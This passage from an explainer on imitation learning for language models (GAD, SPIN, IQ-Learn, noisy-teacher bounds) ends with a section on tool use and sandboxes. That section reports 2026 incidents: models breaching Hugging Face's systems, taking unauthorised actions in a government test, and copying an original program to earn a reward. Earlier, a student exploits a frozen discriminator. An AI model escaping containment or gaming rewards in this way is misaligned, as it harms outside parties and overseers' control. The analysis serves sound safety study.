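The rollouts added a lot of computation. The student had to generate eight answers per prompt in each of two adversarial epochs, which comes to about 3.2 million answers, or 16 for each answer from the teacher. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

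### Old problems in a new setting

Several of GAIL's difficulties reappear in GAD. When Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fine-tuned student and then froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

Pretraining the reward mattered at least as much as pretraining the policy, as it did for CoPT-AIL in simulated control tasks. Skipping the first epoch of fine-tuning lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's LMSYS score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's first epoch lowered it to 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. The form of the loss also mattered, as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 48.9 with the loss that compares pairs of answers but 47.9 with GAIL's original classification loss, only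 0.4 above fine-tuning.

In GAD, the discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers, so it can become worse at detecting mistakes the student has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with stored comparisons from recent rounds. Discriminator-Actor-Critic also trained its discriminator on old rollouts, but it used them to train the policy too, whereas Ma and colleagues train the student only on new answers.

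In the paper's example, a teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal score for A is then 2.77 higher than for B. If earlier students gave the two answers equally often, mixing in their answers reduces the difference to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on any one version of the student. In tests with two students and three judging models, mixing in earlier answers raised results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points with the same amount of discriminator training.

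### Self-play with fixed preferences

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, do without a separate discriminator, as SQIL does. Their method, SPIN, begins with a fine-tuned model p_t, which writes an answer y′ to each prompt in the fine-tuning data. A new model p_θ then trains to prefer the example answer y to y′ by lowering

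$$\log\left(1+e^{-z}\right),\qquad z=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}.$$

At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If λ is 1 and the new model makes the example twice as probable and the old model's answer half as probable, the loss falls to 0.22. The new model then writes the next set of answers, and the process repeats.

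The preference is fixed, as SQIL's rewards are, so the example wins even when the model's own answer is just as good. But SPIN measures each probability relative to the previous model, and this changes where training ends up. Chen and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, each round produces

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

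where p_E is the distribution of the example answers. Take the fork where the expert turns left 90 per cent of the time and SQIL, at a temperature of 1, settles at about 60 per cent. If a SPIN learner starts at 50 per cent with λ = 2, it turns left 75 per cent of the time after one round and 84 per cent after two, and it approaches 90. With λ = 1 it gets there in one round. With λ = 0.5 it overshoots to 99 per cent, returns to 50 and keeps alternating, which is why a larger λ makes training more stable.

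Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on 200,000 example conversations. They used 50,000 of the same prompts and no new examples. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. Two further epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset improved the benchmark average by less than 1 point, so the gain did not come simply from more training on the examples. The example conversations came from OpenAI models, so the test does not show how well SPIN copies people, although Chen and colleagues describe it as learning from human data.

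### Inverse reinforcement learning on tokens

Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, applied GAIL and IQ-Learn to individual tokens. With T5, a family of language models, GAIL worked only when they started from a model trained by behavioural cloning and kept a cloning term in the loss. With the newer PaLM 2, they found GAIL very hard to stabilise.

Most of the IQ-Learn experiments used the offline version, which adds a penalty on implied rewards to the cloning loss and needs no rollouts. It matched or slightly beat fine-tuning on summarisation, translation and the school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K, and T5 models trained this way gave more varied answers. The improvement was larger for small datasets and long answers, where compounding error should matter most.

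Because the offline version already includes the penalty, comparing it with the online version isolates the effect of rollouts. On GSM8K with a small T5 model, adding rollouts barely changed accuracy but made the answers considerably more varied. With the largest T5 model, a cloning update took 1.0 seconds and an IQ-Learn update took 1.4 seconds, and generating a batch of answers for the rollouts added 1.8 seconds.

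Rollouts made the learned reward more informative. For summaries, the total reward from online IQ-Learn had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of the summary's overlap with a reference. For GSM8K, the total reward's correlation with answer correctness was only 0.17. The rewards implied by a cloned model had correlations close to zero on every task.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

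Expert queries can have a much larger effect when the expert is unreliable. The logarithmic-loss result guarantees that a realizable clone comes close to the policy that produced the demonstrations, but if that policy makes mistakes, the clone learns them too. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask what it takes to match the expert without its mistakes. They model the noisy expert as

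$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s),$$

so at each step it has a probability η of drawing its action from a noise distribution ν. A teacher that chooses tokens at random and occasionally picks a bad one behaves roughly like this.

To come within ε of the clean expert, a learner needs about

$$\text{Cloning: }\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\qquad\qquad\text{With queries: }\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

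demonstrations or rounds of querying, ignoring constants. Both bounds assume that the learner knows η and ν, and the cloning bound also needs a condition on the noise that always holds when the clean expert is deterministic. Sriraman and colleagues prove that every method limited to demonstrations has this exponential dependence on H in the worst case. If one token in a hundred is noise, the factor 1/(1 − η)^(H+2) is about 24,000 for answers of 1,000 tokens and 550 million for answers of 2,000. Doubling the length only quadruples the bound for queries.

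The difference comes from what happens after the expert makes a mistake. In a demonstration, the expert continues from its own error, so one wrong token can make the rest of the answer useless. When the learner asks the expert about an answer the learner generated, a wrong reply is only a bad label at one step, because the learner does not have to follow it and the next question still concerns a state on the learner's own path. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose bound does not depend on H, even when the noise is unknown, for a deterministic expert whose noise is not too frequent and is spread over many actions.

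This advantage comes from querying the expert, so GAIL and SQIL do not automatically have it. Their demonstrations would contain the same mistakes, and matching the noisy expert's occupancy measure would reproduce them.

### Adding numbers and solving word problems

Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory with a small model that adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. The noisy teacher replaces each total with a random digit with probability 0.2, and after its first wrong total, everything it writes is random. Even counting random digits that happen to be right, only about 0.3 per cent of full answers contain no error, so 3 million demonstrations include about 9,000 clean ones.

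With the clean teacher, cloning learned fastest. With the noisy teacher, neither cloning nor standard on-policy distillation learned anything useful. The only methods that worked were two versions of NAIL, a variant that Sriraman and colleagues designed, and both reached perfect accuracy.

In standard on-policy distillation, the student samples each token from its probabilities, whereas in NAIL it always picks the most probable token. Suppose the student has learned the noisy teacher's probabilities exactly, so it gives the correct total a probability of 0.83 at every step. If it samples, it too will finish only 0.3 per cent of its answers without an error, and the teacher's replies after the first error are random. If it always picks the most probable token, every total is correct and every reply from the teacher is informative.

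These differences are so large partly because the test's teacher became completely random after one mistake, which real teachers do not do. Cloning did better with milder noise or shorter sums, and a little noise sometimes even helped it, perhaps by exposing the model to unusual states, as added noise does in robot demonstrations.

The second test used GSM8K. The teacher, a billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, solved 59.89 per cent of the problems at a temperature of 1, and the smaller student solved 9.09 per cent before training. To make the teacher noisy, Sriraman and colleagues raised its temperature to 4, and it then solved none of the problems.

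When the teacher was clean, all methods with queries did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40 per cent. This fits the theory of misspecification, since the student was much smaller than the teacher and probably could not copy it exactly. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation failed again. According to the main text, only one version of NAIL remained effective, but according to the appendix, both versions improved on the student's original score. Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities more equal but keeps them in the same order, so the teacher's probabilities can still be useful when its complete answers are not.

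Each training run with queries took about 24 hours, compared with 3 for cloning, although Sriraman and colleagues attribute the difference to an inefficient set-up.

### When the model can use tools

Many language models can also run code, edit files or open web pages. The state then includes whatever a tool returns, so the dynamics are no longer known, and an action may be irreversible. Cloning can learn from recordings of tool calls without running them. On-policy distillation and GAD have to run or simulate the student's tool calls, because what the student writes next depends on the results.

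GAD's training involves 3.2 million answers. Even if each answer had a one in a million chance of causing damage, the chance of at least one damaging action would be 96 per cent.

Developers therefore run much of this training in *sandboxes*. OpenAI describes these as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions while restricting which code it can run and whether it can affect the outside world. A sandbox protects other people only if the model cannot get out.

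In 2026, models got past such limits. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. It also reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

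OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, it used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring, and delayed its largest planned run while it did smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

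OpenAI also found that training may have encouraged some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, the models increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. One model that had to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied the answer and earned the reward for completing the task.

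These incidents show the risk of letting a model act during training and testing. They are not evidence of a fault in GAIL or SQIL, because the reward in OpenAI's example was for completing a task, not for resembling an expert.

A reward for imitation could still have the same weakness. GAD's discriminator takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so it would give a copied program the same score as an identical one the student wrote itself. A discriminator that also took the tool calls as input could distinguish them, provided the demonstrations included the teacher's tool calls.
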